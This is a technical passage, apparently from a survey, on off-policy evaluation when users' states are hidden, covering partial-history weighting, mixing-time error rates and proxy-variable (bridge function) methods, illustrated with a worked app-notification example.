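Each reward gets the weights for its own day and the k days before it. The target policy must react only to the current observation, and the goal is to estimate its average daily reward once the effects of the starting point have worn off.

The *mixing time* t₀ measures how long past treatment keeps affecting users' states. If two groups of users start with different mixes of states and are put under the same policy, the gap between the mixes is assumed to shrink each day to at most exp(−1/t₀) of its previous size, so at most 37 per cent of it is left after t₀ days. The gap is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes give to any event. In the notification example, always sending shrinks the gap to 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of its size each day, which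 gives a t₀ of about 2. The coin and always holding shrink it slightly faster.

On average, V̂(k) equals the reward that users would earn if they started in the log's usual mix of states and then spent k days under the target policy before the day in question. That mix differs from the target policy's own long-run mix by at most exp(−k/t₀). If expected rewards lie between −M and M, the bias is therefore at most

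2M · exp(−k/t₀).

The variance depends on how far apart the two policies are. The *overlap constant* ζ is a number such that π(a | z) ≤ exp(ζ) · b(a | z) for every action and observation. For always sending and a fair coin, the ratio is 2 and ζ = log 2, or about 0.69. Each extra day in the window can multiply the average squared weight by exp(ζ), so the main variance term is

exp(ζk) · (M₂ + 2M²) / (n(T − k)),

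where M₂ bounds the average squared reward. (A window of k has k + 1 ratios, so a strict count gives exp(ζ(k + 1)), but this changes only the constant.)

The table shows both effects for the always-send policy, using the coin-toss log after the log's share of receptive users has settled at its long-run level of 56 per cent.

| Window k | Expected estimate | Weight | Share of user-days with nonzero weight |
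|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.433 | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 0.290 | 16 | 1 in 16 |
| 5 | 0.264 | 64 | 1 in 64 |
| 9 | 0.252 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| True value | 0.250 | | |

A window that is too short can reverse a ranking. Suppose a notification raised that day's return rate by 0.1 in both states instead of lowering it, but made users weary just as before. Weighting only today's action would give sending a value of 0.63 and holding 0.53, but their long-run values are 0.45 and 0.68.

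The squared bias falls like exp(−2k/t₀) and the variance grows like exp(ζk)/(nT). Setting the two equal gives the best window,

k = t₀/(t₀ζ + 2) · log(C₀nT), with C₀ = 4M²/(M₂ + 2M²),

and a mean-squared error proportional to (nT)^(−2/(t₀ζ + 2)). The exponent for a fully recorded MDP with good coverage is 1, which statisticians call the parametric rate. Here it is always smaller, but the error does shrink as the log gets longer. If nothing limits how long the past can matter, a longer horizon only makes the problem harder.

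Because of the difference in exponents, reducing the error can take far more data than it would at the parametric rate. Suppose users take t₀ = 10 days to forget and ζ = log 2. The root-mean-square error then falls like (nT)^(−1/8.93), so halving it takes 2^8.93, or about 490, times as much data, compared with four times as much at the parametric rate. With a million user-days, the best window is 15 or 16 days, but the bias bound is still about 0.43M, which is of little use for a reward between 0 and 1. In the notification example, where t₀ is about 2, halving the error takes about ten times as much data.

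A target policy closer to the logging policy takes much less data to evaluate. If the new policy sent notifications with probability 0.6 instead of always, ζ would fall to log 1.2, and with t₀ = 10 the factor of 490 would drop to 14.

### Why no other method does better in general

Hu and Wager prove that no estimator can improve on this exponent under the mixing and overlap assumptions alone. They construct two cases that are hard to tell apart from the logged data but in which the target policy has very different values.

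The hidden state is the user's position on a ladder with Q rungs. On a day without treatment, the user falls to the bottom. On a day with treatment, the user climbs one rung (or stays put if already at the top) with probability exp(−1/t₀) and otherwise falls to the bottom. The target policy always treats, while the logging policy treats with probability exp(−ζ). Rewards average zero on every rung except the top, where they average +Δ in one case and −Δ in the other. The log contains treatments and noisy rewards, but not rungs.

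With t₀ = 10, ζ = log 2 and ten steps to climb, a user spends 37 per cent of days at the top under the target policy, but about one day in 2,800 under the logging policy. The evaluator can learn the sign of Δ only from unbroken runs of ten treatments, which are rare. Even after such a run, the user is at the top only 37 per cent of the time, and the evaluator cannot tell when.

This last difficulty explains the 2 in the exponent. Unbroken runs of length Q − 1 occur with frequency exp(−ζ(Q − 1)), and the average reward after one differs from zero by only Δ · exp(−(Q − 1)/t₀). A signal k times weaker takes k² times as much data to detect, so the data required grows like exp((Q − 1)(ζ + 2/t₀)). If the log recorded the rung, the evaluator could look only at days when the user had reached the top, and 1/t₀ would replace 2/t₀. The hardest ladder gets taller as the log grows, and its height matches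 the length of the best window up to constants.

In this construction, the effect appears only after a long streak is complete, as when a person puts up with nine notifications in a row and switches them off at the tenth. Real users may instead tire gradually, and that fatigue shows up after shorter runs, which are common in the log. Hu and Wager leave open whether further assumptions, such as a small number of hidden states, would allow a faster rate.

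Target policies that react to the whole history are even harder to evaluate. Zhang and Jiang consider *model-free* methods, which query the target policy only on histories in the log. They prove that no such method can succeed with data that grows only polynomially with the horizon, even if the logging policy was memoryless and each observation is informative about the hidden state. A fitted POMDP can avoid this limit because it generates new histories on which the evaluator can query the target policy. Zhang and Jiang prove that this works if the logging policy was memoryless or if single observations are informative enough. They conjecture that the problem is intractable if neither condition holds. *Revealing After Overwriting* (2026) gives an exponential lower bound for logging policies that depend on history, such as that of an app that sends fewer messages after a user ignores several.

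### Choosing the window in practice

The formula for the best k uses t₀, which an evaluator rarely knows. Hu and Wager instead use *Lepski's method*, a general statistical procedure for balancing bias against variance. The evaluator computes an estimate and an interval for every window length up to a maximum, then picks the smallest k for which the intervals for k and all longer windows share a point. In effect, the evaluator shortens the window until shortening it further would move the estimate by more than its noise can explain.

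The first test used simulated users with a visible variable, a hidden variable that responded to treatment, and a fixed hidden type. The logging policy assigned treatments by fair coin flips over 300 steps, while the target policy treated users only when the visible variable was 0. In 10,000 runs, the error fell and then rose as the window length k grew. The best k increased from 3 to 5 as the number of users rose from 100 to 900. Lepski's method most often chose 2 in small samples and 3 or 4 in larger ones, with an error close to the best available. The formula did better in small samples, but it had the advantage of using the true mixing time.

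The other simulation imitated a mobile-health study of people with type 1 diabetes. The log covered ten days of hourly blood glucose and physical activity, and the logging policy injected insulin each hour with probability 0.3. The target policy injected insulin whenever glucose reached 125. Food intake was hidden. Over 100,000 runs, the best window was 8 hours with few patients and 11 with many, and Lepski's method again came reasonably close.

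The diabetes simulation is a weaker test of latent state than it may seem. The simulated patients' meals did not depend on earlier meals or on insulin, so most of the memory was in the glucose level, which the log recorded. The simulation shows that the method works under slow change, but does not show that it works when treatments affect a hidden state.

### Do users forget?

The mixing assumption is strong when the system is a person. It must hold from every starting state, and also under the target policy, which nobody has run. For any two users under the same policy, the distributions of tomorrow's state must overlap by at least 1 − exp(−1/t₀), or about 10 per cent when t₀ is 10.

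Hu and Wager let each user follow different dynamics and require only that the effects of past treatment fade. Passing fatigue fits this assumption well, since someone who had too many messages last week and someone who had none may be in much the same condition a fortnight later. Daily mood probably fits too. A lifelong dislike of notifications never fades, but it causes limited trouble because users' dynamics can differ. When the evaluator generalises to a whole population, permanent differences between users add an error of at most M²/n, which shrinks with more users but not with longer records.

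The assumption fails when the policy itself causes lasting changes in users. A person who has concluded that an app's advice is useless may still think so a year later, no matter how the app behaves. Users with this belief never converge with users without it, so there is no finite t₀. The estimate would reflect people whose beliefs formed mostly under the old policy, and it could miss the main effect of the new one.

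Users who quit cause a different problem. Suppose an active user has a 1 per cent chance each day of deleting the app for good. The assumption can hold, because everyone eventually ends up in the same state, but t₀ is then at least about 100. With ζ = log 2, halving the error would take roughly 2^71 times the data. The long-run average is also useless here, because everyone eventually leaves under every policy. The company wants to know the total reward before users leave.

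Lepski's method gives little protection here. If a state takes hundreds of days to fade, lengthening the window from three days to ten barely moves the estimate, just as it would if users forgot quickly. All the intervals overlap, so the method selects a short window.

Even when mixing fails, the window estimate with known propensities is an unbiased estimate of the reward on the last of k + 1 days under the target policy, starting from whatever condition the logging policy left users in. That may be the more relevant number for a company considering a two-week trial.

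### Recorded states and smaller changes

Part of the difficulty comes from not seeing the state and part from poor coverage. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, separate the two by studying the case where the log records the full state. Earlier work had mostly assumed strong overlap, meaning that ω(s), the ratio of a state's frequency under the target policy to its frequency in the log, is bounded. Mehrabi and Wager allow ω(s) to be unbounded if large values are rare enough that the probability of ω(s)^(1+δ) exceeding x is at most C/x, for some constants C and δ > 0.

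Mixing and policy overlap alone guarantee this with δ = 1/(ζt₀). The doubly robust estimator caps the state ratios at a level that rises as the log grows, so the bias from capping fades. If the fitted ratios and reward model are accurate enough, its mean-squared error has exponent 2/(1 + ζt₀) when ζt₀ is above 1, and reaches the parametric rate when ζt₀ is below 1. With t₀ = 10 and ζ = log 2, halving the root-mean-squared error takes about 240 times the data, so the worst case requires a lot of data even with complete records.

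Recording the state can help far more for a particular population. If the notification service recorded which users were weary, the evaluator would find weary users only 1.7 times as common under a policy of always sending as in the coin-toss log. Strong overlap would then hold, and halving the error would take four times as much data instead of ten times as much.

Mehrabi and Wager also simulated a 20-rung version of the ladder, where the top rung was about 19 trillion times as common under the target policy as in the log. Capping the ratios gave a much smaller error than leaving them uncapped. The simulation used the true ratios, though, so it does not test how well an evaluator could estimate them.

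When the state is hidden, an evaluator can save data by asking about a smaller change. Lai and Wager (2026), in *Estimating Dynamic Marginal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness*, estimate how the policy value would respond to a slight shift in the logging policy, such as sending notifications with probability 0.51 instead of 0.50. For a shift of size ε, the effect per unit of ε is

Θ = Σₜ E[sₜ · (rₜ + … + r_H)],

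where sₜ is the derivative of log π_ε(aₜ | hₜ) with respect to ε, at ε = 0. In the coin-toss log, sₜ is +2 after a notification and −2 after a day without one. Each term has a single weight, because the derivative of a product of probabilities is a sum in which only one factor changes at a time. The weights therefore do not multiply over the horizon, and the method needs neither the full state nor a mixing assumption. Over two days in the notification example Θ is −0.35, so raising the probability by 0.01 would cost 0.0035 returns per user.

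One of Lai and Wager's simulations involves a latent state much like those in this field's applications. Each consumer judges a price against a private reference price, which drifts towards the prices they have recently seen. A higher price loses sales today but makes later prices look better. With 5,000 consumers and eight periods, a neural network that predicted future revenue from the recorded history had a root-mean-square error of 1.11, mostly from bias. Weighting alone had an error of 0.79, mostly from noise. A doubly robust estimator, which combined the two, had an error of 0.40 and almost no bias. In a separate simulation with a hidden regime and 1,000 trajectories, the doubly robust estimator's error grew with the horizon, from 0.10 at two steps to about 1.0 at ten, but not exponentially.

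*Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* (Johari, Peng and Xing, 2025) uses a similar derivative to approximate the effect of a large change, from never treating to always treating. Its estimator uses a log in which treatment was assigned at random, and compares rewards over the few steps after treatment with rewards over the few steps after no treatment. It needs no record of the state, but it assumes mixing. In the coin-toss log, the difference between sending and holding is −0.10 counting only the same day, −0.40 over five days and −0.43 counting the whole effect. The true long-run difference between always sending and always holding is also −0.43.

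The approximation works here because the effects of successive notifications nearly add up. On Hu and Wager's ladder, with ten steps to climb and treatment on half of all days, extrapolating from the derivative would predict a difference of 0.007Δ between always and never treating. But the true difference is 0.37Δ, because almost all of the effect appears only in users whom the service treats without a break.

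## Can a policy's value be recovered from confounded logs, and what does a proxy add?

A confounded log of actions and rewards does not determine a new policy's value, because users who would respond differently to that policy can leave identical logs. Recording extra variables as proxies can make that value recoverable, but only if the evaluator assumes something about how the proxies relate to the hidden state.

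### Two worlds with the same log

On the first day of the notification example, 29 per cent of users get a notification and return, 21 per cent get one and stay away, 16 per cent return without one, and 34 per cent get none and stay away. In this world, always sending has a value of 0.40 and always holding has a value of 0.50.

In a second world with no hidden state, the service tosses a fair coin to decide whether to notify each user. Users return with probability 0.58 after a notification and 0.32 without one. All four percentages are the same as before (for instance, 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29), so a larger log would not distinguish the two worlds. But always sending is now worth 0.58 and always holding 0.32.

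An evaluator cannot tell from actions and rewards alone whether a log is confounded, because any such log, however many days it covers, could have come from an unconfounded world. In that world, each action and each reward depends only on the recorded history, with the frequencies found in the log. The fitted weights that failed earlier would be correct there.

A policy value is *identified* if the distribution of the logged data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations. A false assumption can identify a wrong value. For example, assuming that the service tossed a coin would incorrectly identify the value of always sending as 0.58.

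### Adjusting for clues to the state

If the log recorded each user's state, the evaluator could calculate the return rate after a notification separately for receptive and weary users, then weight each rate by that group's share of the population to get the true value of 0.40. Rawat does the same for an engine whose grade affects both how fast it wears and whether the operator keeps it running. Ignoring the grade gave an estimated policy value of 4.74 when the true value was 5.34, while averaging over the recorded grade reduced the error to about 0.01.

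An app may well record how long people use it, even though nobody records their weariness. Suppose each user finishes a session shortly before the day's decision, and the log shows whether that session was long and whether the one before it was.

| | Receptive | Weary |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the current session is long | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the previous session was long | 0.8 | 0.2 |

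Given the state, the two sessions are independent of each other, and the service decides by the state without looking at either.

Adjusting for the current session's length as if it were the state gives 0.52 for always sending and 0.36 for always holding. Adjusting for the lengths of both sessions gives 0.49 and 0.41. Both pairs are closer to the truth than 0.58 and 0.32, but they still put the policies in the wrong order. Among users with the same two session lengths, some are receptive and some weary, and the service still picked out the receptive ones.

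Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) explain in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* that adjusting for a single two-valued proxy generally reduces the bias but cannot remove it. If the hidden variable has more than two values, even reducing the bias seems to need further assumptions.

### Reading the mix of users from two proxies

The evaluator can get the exact answer from the same two sessions by using them differently. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derived conditions under which a causal effect can be recovered using proxies for a hidden confounder, and Miao and colleagues later found weaker conditions. Their idea is to use the previous session to sort users into groups and the current session to estimate how receptive each group is.

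| Group | Current session long | Returned next day |
|---|---|---|
| Notified, previous session long | 86.5% | 66.5% |
| Notified, previous session short | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Not notified, previous session long | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Not notified, previous session short | 33.5% | 23.5% |
| All users | 60.0% | 45.0% |

Every number here comes from the log. The notification is sent after the current session ends, so it cannot lengthen that session, and the previous session affects the current one only through the state. So if long current sessions are more common in one group than in another, receptive users must be more common there too.

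In the whole population, 60 per cent of current sessions are long. The percentage is the same among notified users whose previous session was short, so this group must have the same mix of receptive and weary users as the population. Its return rate of 40 per cent is therefore the value of always sending. Users who received no notification and whose previous session was long also match the population, so their return rate of 50 per cent is the value of always holding.

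These exact matches are a coincidence. Usually no group matches, and the evaluator has to extrapolate, which with two hidden states means drawing a straight line. Both the return rate and the share of long sessions change linearly with the share of receptive users, so the value of always sending is the height, at 60 per cent, of the line through the points for the two notified groups.

The effect of a notification can be calculated from the same table. Among users with a short previous session, those notified returned 16.5 percentage points more often than the others, but long sessions were also 26.5 points more common among them. On the line, each extra point of long sessions goes with one extra point of returns. The difference in the mix of users therefore adds 26.5 points to the difference in returns, and the true effect of the notification is 16.5 − 26.5 = −10 points. Miao and colleagues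 show that when all the variables are jointly normal, this calculation takes only two linear regressions.

### The outcome bridge

A line works for two states and two session lengths. The general tool is the *outcome bridge*, a function h(W, a) of the current session W and the action a. Its average in each hidden state equals the expected reward in that state:

E[h(W, a) | u] = E[r | u, a].

Nobody can solve this equation directly, because u is hidden. The evaluator instead solves a version that replaces the state with the previous session Z:

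E[h(W, a) | Z, a] = E[r | Z, a].

For sending, the table supplies two equations:

- 0.865 · h(long) + 0.135 · h(short) = 0.665
- 0.600 · h(long) + 0.400 · h(short) = 0.400

The solution is 0.8 after a long session and −0.2 after a short one. For holding, the corresponding equations give 0.9 and −0.1. Averaging over the current sessions of all users, 60 per cent of which are long, gives the policy values:

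- always send: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.40
- always hold: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.50

A bridge value can be −0.2 even though the reward is either 0 or 1, because it isn't the return rate of any group of users. Only its average within a state has a meaning. That average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.7 for receptive users and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = 0.1 for weary users, matching the return rates in those states. If session length revealed the state perfectly, the bridge values would be 0.7 and 0.1. But three in ten weary users have a long session and contribute 0.8 each, so the other seven have to contribute less than zero to bring the average down to 0.1. Bridge values become more extreme as the proxy reveals less about the state.

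When the state and both proxies have the same finite number of values, Miao and colleagues write the whole procedure as one matrix formula:

P(r | always a) = P(r | Z, a) · P(W | Z, a)⁻¹ · P(W).

Everything on the right is in the log. The evaluator never learns that receptive users have long sessions 90 per cent of the time, or what share of users are receptive.

### What the proxies must satisfy

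The two sessions must meet different conditions. The current session W is the *outcome-side proxy*, which many papers call a negative control outcome. Given the hidden state, W must be independent of both the action and the other proxy. In the example, this means the service did not use the current session to choose its action, and notifications did not change the session. W may affect the reward directly.

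The previous session Z is the *action-side proxy*, or negative control action. The service may base its decision on Z, but Z must be independent of the reward (whether the user comes back) given the state and the action.

The hidden state must also account for all the confounding, and the service must have had some chance of taking each action in every state.

The remaining requirement is that the proxies carry enough information about the state. For the action-side proxy, the formal condition is *completeness*:

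if E[g(U) | Z, a] = 0 for every value of Z, then g(U) = 0 in every state.

In other words, any function of the hidden state that isn't always zero must have a nonzero average in at least one group that Z defines. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser, 2025) explains that with finitely many states, this condition requires linear independence, so Z must have at least as many values as the state. W must also be informative enough for a bridge to exist. If the state and both proxies have k values each, the matrix P(W | Z, a) must be invertible for each action. With k = 2, the two sessions must be correlated both among notified users and among users who weren't notified.

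Completeness lets the evaluator replace the hidden state with Z. Suppose a function h solves the observable equation, and let g(u) be the difference between the expected reward and the average of h in state u. Once the state is known, Z has no further connection with the reward or W, so both sides of the observable equation are averages over the states in each Z group. So g averages to zero in every group, and completeness then makes it zero in every state. The average of h over the population is therefore the policy value. If W has more values than the state, the equation may have many solutions, but they all give the same policy value because the argument holds for each.

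Kuroki and Pearl's method recovers more than the bridge method but requires stronger assumptions. Guo and colleagues describe how it reconstructs the joint distribution of the hidden and recorded variables, up to the labels of the hidden states. In the notification example, it would recover the 0.9 and the 0.3, and the return rates of 0.7 and 0.1. It uses the reward as another view of the state, so the reward must be independent of both proxies given the state and action. The bridge method allows W to affect the reward, but it does not recover how users in each state respond.

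### Where proxies come from

*Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (Cui, Pu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a study of Covid-19 vaccination that used immunisation visits before the vaccine became available as the action-side proxy, and later diagnoses of conditions such as injuries and eye disorders as the outcome-side proxy. The vaccine should not prevent injuries, and an old flu jab should have little effect on who catches Covid, but both proxies presumably reflect how readily someone sees a doctor.

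Another common outcome-side proxy is the outcome measured before the decision. For an app, this could be whether the user returned yesterday, provided the service did not act on it. Systems that take several actions at once may offer more candidates. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, a 2019 paper on counterexamples to identification, points out that each action can be an outcome-side proxy for the others if only the hidden state links them.

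An action-side proxy need not be related to the state in the population as a whole. Cui and colleagues note that it can be an *instrument*, a variable that shifts the action but is otherwise unrelated to the state and the reward. Suppose the service's daily cap on notifications varied randomly. On days with a tight cap, the service might notify only the most receptive users, so the cap would be related to the state among notified users.

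### The action bridge

The outcome bridge takes the place of a model of rewards. The *action bridge*, which Cui and colleagues introduced, takes the place of the importance weight. It is a function q(Z, a) of the action-side proxy whose average, among users in state u who received action a, equals the weight that the evaluator would use if the state were visible:

E[q(Z, a) | u, a] = 1 / b(a | u).

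The evaluator finds it by solving an equation in recorded variables, this time with the current session standing in for the state:

E[q(Z, a) | W, a] = 1 / P(a | W).

The service notified 65 per cent of users with a long current session and 27.5 per cent of those with a short one, so the right-hand sides for sending are 1.54 and 3.64. Solving the equations gives a weight of 0 for a long previous session and 6.25 for a short one. Among notified users, these weights average 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.25 in the receptive state and 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 in the weary state, which match the correct weights from the known propensities. Notified users with a short previous session make up 16 per cent of the log and 40 per cent of them return, so the estimate is 0.16 × 6.25 × 0.40 = 0.40. For holding, the weights are swapped and the estimate is 0.50.

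For this method, W is the proxy that must be complete for the state. The action bridge has an advantage when the evaluator wants more than an average. According to *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026), the same action bridge gives the probability that the outcome falls below any threshold, whereas the outcome bridge must be solved again for each threshold.

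*An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020) describes estimators that combine the two bridges and remain unbiased in large samples if the model for either one is correct. Suppose an evaluator had the right action bridge but used the naive return rate of 0.58 in place of the outcome bridge for sending. The weighted correction would be 0.16 × 6.25 × (0.40 − 0.58) = −0.18, which would bring the estimate back to 0.40. The ordinary doubly robust estimator had no such correction and stayed at 0.58.

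### How a proxy goes wrong

Suppose the evaluator records the session after the notification instead of the one before it. Some users open the app, deal with the message and leave, so a notification lowers the chance of a long session by 0.2 in both states. The outcome bridge for sending becomes 1 and 0, which looks reasonable. But because the method attributes the notification's effect on sessions to a difference between users, it estimates values of 0.50 for sending and 0.40 for holding, when the true values are 0.40 and 0.50.

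Habit can invalidate the action-side proxy. If a long session yesterday raises the probability that people return tomorrow by 0.1, whatever their state, the true values rise to 0.45 and 0.55, but the bridge estimates are 0.40 and 0.60. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) covers the case where only some candidate action-side proxies are valid, and states that using the invalid ones will generally bias the estimate.

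One could fix this by counting the habit as part of the hidden state, since the previous session would then have no separate effect. A broad enough definition of the state will satisfy almost any independence condition. But a broader state has more values, and the proxies must be informative enough to distinguish them. This seems to me the central difficulty with applying the method to people, whose moods, habits and beliefs all change at once.

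Suppose that, in the notification example, half of the weary users are bored and half are annoyed. After a notification, 20 per cent of bored users return and no annoyed users do. The service notifies bored users with probability 0.3 and annoyed users with probability 0.1, and both groups have the session lengths of weary users. Always sending is still worth 0.40, but the bridge estimate is 0.425, because the notified weary users are mostly bored and session length does not distinguish them from annoyed users. Completeness fails because a function equal to 1 for bored users, −3 for annoyed users and 0 for receptive users averages to zero among notified users, whatever their previous session length. The equations still have a solution, so the evaluator would not notice the failure.

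Guo and colleagues point out that Kuroki and Pearl's approach can sometimes work with proxies that have fewer values than the state. A 1977 theorem by Joseph Kruskal implies that two proxies with three values each and a reward with four can be enough to distinguish four hidden states, if their distributions differ sufficiently between states. This doesn't help separate bored users from annoyed ones, because their sessions have the same distribution.

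A proxy that is barely related to the state can formally satisfy completeness but is of little use. Suppose the previous session was long for 52 per cent of receptive users and 48 per cent of weary ones. The two notified groups would then have nearly the same share of long current sessions, 78.8 and 77.2 per cent, and the evaluator would have to extend the line through them down to 60 per cent. If the measured return rate of the first group were one percentage point too high, the estimate for always sending would drop from 0.40 to 0.29. In the original example, the same error in either group would move the estimate by at most 0.01.

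Tennenholtz and colleagues use past and present observations as proxies over many steps. They note that if the state is drawn afresh each time, the last observation, such as the user's previous session, carries no useful information about the current state. If a user's mood each day is unrelated to the day before, the evaluation would need two separate proxies from the same day.

### What the data can check

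An evaluator can tell from the log whether the proxies are related to each other. Miao and colleagues stress that their invertibility condition involves only recorded variables, so an evaluator can check it. But the check assumes a known number of hidden states. In the example with bored and annoyed users, the two sessions are strongly correlated and the matrix is invertible, yet the estimate is wrong.

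Completeness cannot generally be tested when the variables are continuous. Cui and colleagues argue that it is commonly satisfied, because it holds for many standard statistical models and, under mild conditions, for almost all distributions in which Z has more dimensions than the state. This is only limited reassurance in practice, because a distribution can satisfy completeness and still be very close to one that doesn't, as in the example above with 52 and 48 per cent. Bennett and Kallus instead assume directly that both bridges exist given the hidden state, which is a weaker assumption but no easier to verify.

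The evaluator cannot confirm the independence conditions from any log either. In a third world, there could be no hidden state, the service could decide by looking at the two sessions, and the sessions themselves could affect who returns. With suitable probabilities, this world produces exactly the same log of sessions, actions and rewards as the original example. The ordinary adjustment for both sessions is correct there, so always sending is worth 0.49 and always holding is worth 0.41. The evaluator can rule this world out only with outside knowledge, such as the service's code, which would show whether the decision used session length.

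The data can sometimes show that the conditions are false. If the log groups previous sessions into short, medium and long, and there are two hidden states, the conditions require the three groups of notified users to lie on one line. If they clearly do not, either a proxy is invalid or there are more states than the evaluator assumed. An estimated return rate well below 0 or above 1 is also a warning. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) tries to select valid proxies from data in which some candidates affect the outcome, though any such method must rest on its own assumptions.

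Weaker proxies may still be enough to test whether the action has any effect at all. Miao and colleagues give such a test, which can work when the action-side proxy has too few values to identify the policy value. If notifications had no effect in either state, one outcome bridge would fit both notified and unnotified users. In the example, the bridges differ (0.8 and −0.2 for sending, 0.9 and −0.1 for holding), so notifications must have an effect.

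The test can work with the current session alone, but only if there are more actions than hidden states. A service that could also send a silent notification would have three actions and two states, which is enough. If the service can only send or hold, a single bridge can always fit both return rates, and the evaluator gets only a range of possible values.

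## How can past and current observations serve as proxies over many steps?

When a user's state changes slowly, yesterday's session and today's are both noisy measurements of today's state, so the log contains a new pair of proxies for each decision. Tennenholtz and colleagues used such proxies to build what they believe is the first off-policy evaluation method for POMDPs. They found this surprising because feedback between actions and hidden states generally makes evaluation harder.

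### Two views of the same moment

In a POMDP, the past affects the future only through the current hidden state and the current action. Given those two, yesterday's session is independent of whether the user returns, so it can serve as the action-side proxy. Today's session depends only on today's state, so it can serve as the outcome-side proxy. Today's session then becomes the action-side proxy for tomorrow's decision.

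Using past and current observations as proxies requires a state that persists, since yesterday's session is otherwise no guide to today's mood. Partial-history weighting requires the opposite, a state that fades, so a long-lasting belief that makes last week's behaviour a good proxy also undermines that method.

### Following the notification log to the second day

The notification example shows how the method moves from one day to the next. Sessions are again long with probability 0.9 for receptive users and 0.3 for weary ones. Every user must have a session every day, including those who did not return to the app, so the sessions here are visits to the company's website. On the second day, the evaluator groups users by that day's action and the length of their first-day session.

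| Group on the second day | Second-day session long | Returned next day |
|---|---|---|
| Notified, first-day session long | 82.6% | 62.6% |
| Notified, first-day session short | 73.1% | 53.1% |
| Not notified, first-day session long | 48.5% | 38.5% |
| Not notified, first-day session short | 38.3% | 28.3% |

Tennenholtz and colleagues begin with a case where the new policy makes only one decision. Suppose the service behaved as usual on the first day and notified everyone on the second. In the log, 62.4 per cent of second-day sessions are long. At that share, the line through the two notified groups gives a return rate of 42.4 per cent, which is correct for this policy.

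A policy that also notifies everyone on the first day would leave users in a worse state by the second, so the evaluator needs to know what share of second-day sessions would be long. Users who got a notification on the first day after a short previous session had the same mix of states as the whole population, so the evaluator can use their share of long sessions on the second day, which was 54 per cent. At that share, the line for notified users gives a return rate of 34 per cent, which is the true second-day value of always sending.

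For always holding, the matching first-day group consists of users who had a long previous session and got no notification. On the second day, 69 per cent of them had a long session, and at that value the line for users without a notification gives 59 per cent. Adding the first-day values gives the correct totals of 0.74 and 1.09, which include the effect of habituation that the fitted weights left out.

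The second-day estimate is more sensitive to error than the first. Both notified groups lie well above 54 per cent, so the evaluator has to extend the line a long way. An error of one percentage point in the return rate of the group with short first-day sessions would move the estimate by three points.

### The weight matrices

Tennenholtz and colleagues' first theorem does the same calculation for any number of steps, states and observations. Write zₜ for the observation in a particular history, and Oₜ where a vector or matrix runs over every possible observation at step t. The probability of a reward under the target policy π is

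P^π(rₜ) = Σ π(a₁ | h₁) ⋯ π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(rₜ, zₜ | aₜ, Oₜ₋₁) · Mₜ ⋯ M₁,

where the sum runs over all observable histories and the *weight matrices* are

- M₁ = P(O₁ | a₁, O₀)⁻¹ · P(O₁)
- Mᵢ = P(Oᵢ | aᵢ, Oᵢ₋₁)⁻¹ · P(Oᵢ, zᵢ₋₁ | aᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₂) for later steps.

Every probability on the right except the target policy's comes from the log. M₁ combines the groups of users who received action a₁ so that their sessions match those of the whole population. For sending, it gives a weight of 0 to users with a long previous session and 1 to users with a short one. The right-hand factor in M₂ carries that combination forward to the next day's sessions, and the inverse finds the combination of second-day groups that reproduces them. For always sending, the second-day weights are about −2 and 3, which is equivalent to extending the line. The observation O₀ must be recorded before the first decision or come from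 a separate reading of the initial state.

The target policy can react to observations. Suppose it sends a notification only after a long session. Among the notified users who match the population on the first day, 33 per cent had a long session and returned. Among the matching users without a notification, 11 per cent had a short session and returned. The policy's first-day value is the sum, 0.44. The formula must include the joint probability of rₜ and zₜ because the evaluator has to know which returns followed long sessions and which followed short ones.

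The theorem assumes that there are at least as many possible observations as hidden states and that every matrix P(Oᵢ | aᵢ, Oᵢ₋₁) is invertible. Taken literally, these assumptions allow only equal numbers. The proof factors the matrix as

P(Oᵢ | aᵢ, Oᵢ₋₁) = P(Oᵢ | aᵢ, Uᵢ) · P(Uᵢ | aᵢ, Oᵢ₋₁),

where Uᵢ runs over the hidden states, so its rank cannot exceed the number of states. With two states and three session lengths, the three-by-three matrix has no inverse. Merging two of the lengths would usually solve the problem, but an evaluator has to know the number of states to do this correctly. When the state is redrawn independently at every step, the columns of the matrix are identical and no merging helps.

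The sum is also long, because every possible history needs its own product of matrices.

### Separating what the log records from what it hides

In an ordinary POMDP, the hidden state includes everything that matters about the user, even what the log records exactly. If an app distinguishes 50 recorded situations and each user has one of two moods, the full state has 100 values, and the first theorem requires matrices of that size. Estimating their inverses could require a very large log.

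Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore propose the *decoupled POMDP*, which splits the state into a recorded part and a hidden part. Both parts change over time and can influence each other. The hidden part also emits a signal that depends on nothing else. In their simulated clinic, which fits this model, the signal comes from the doctor's notes.

Within each current recorded situation, the second theorem uses the signal as the outcome-side proxy and the previous recorded situation as the action-side proxy. The matrices need only as many rows and columns as the hidden part has values. In the app example, the evaluator would invert a two-by-two matrix for each action and recorded situation instead of a hundred-by-hundred matrix for each action.

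The evaluator also has some choice in which rows and columns to use. With 50 previous situations and two moods, an evaluator could use any of 1,225 pairs of situations. They could pick a pair that keeps the inverse stable, or compare the answers from several pairs. Wide disagreement among the answers would suggest a false assumption or too little data.

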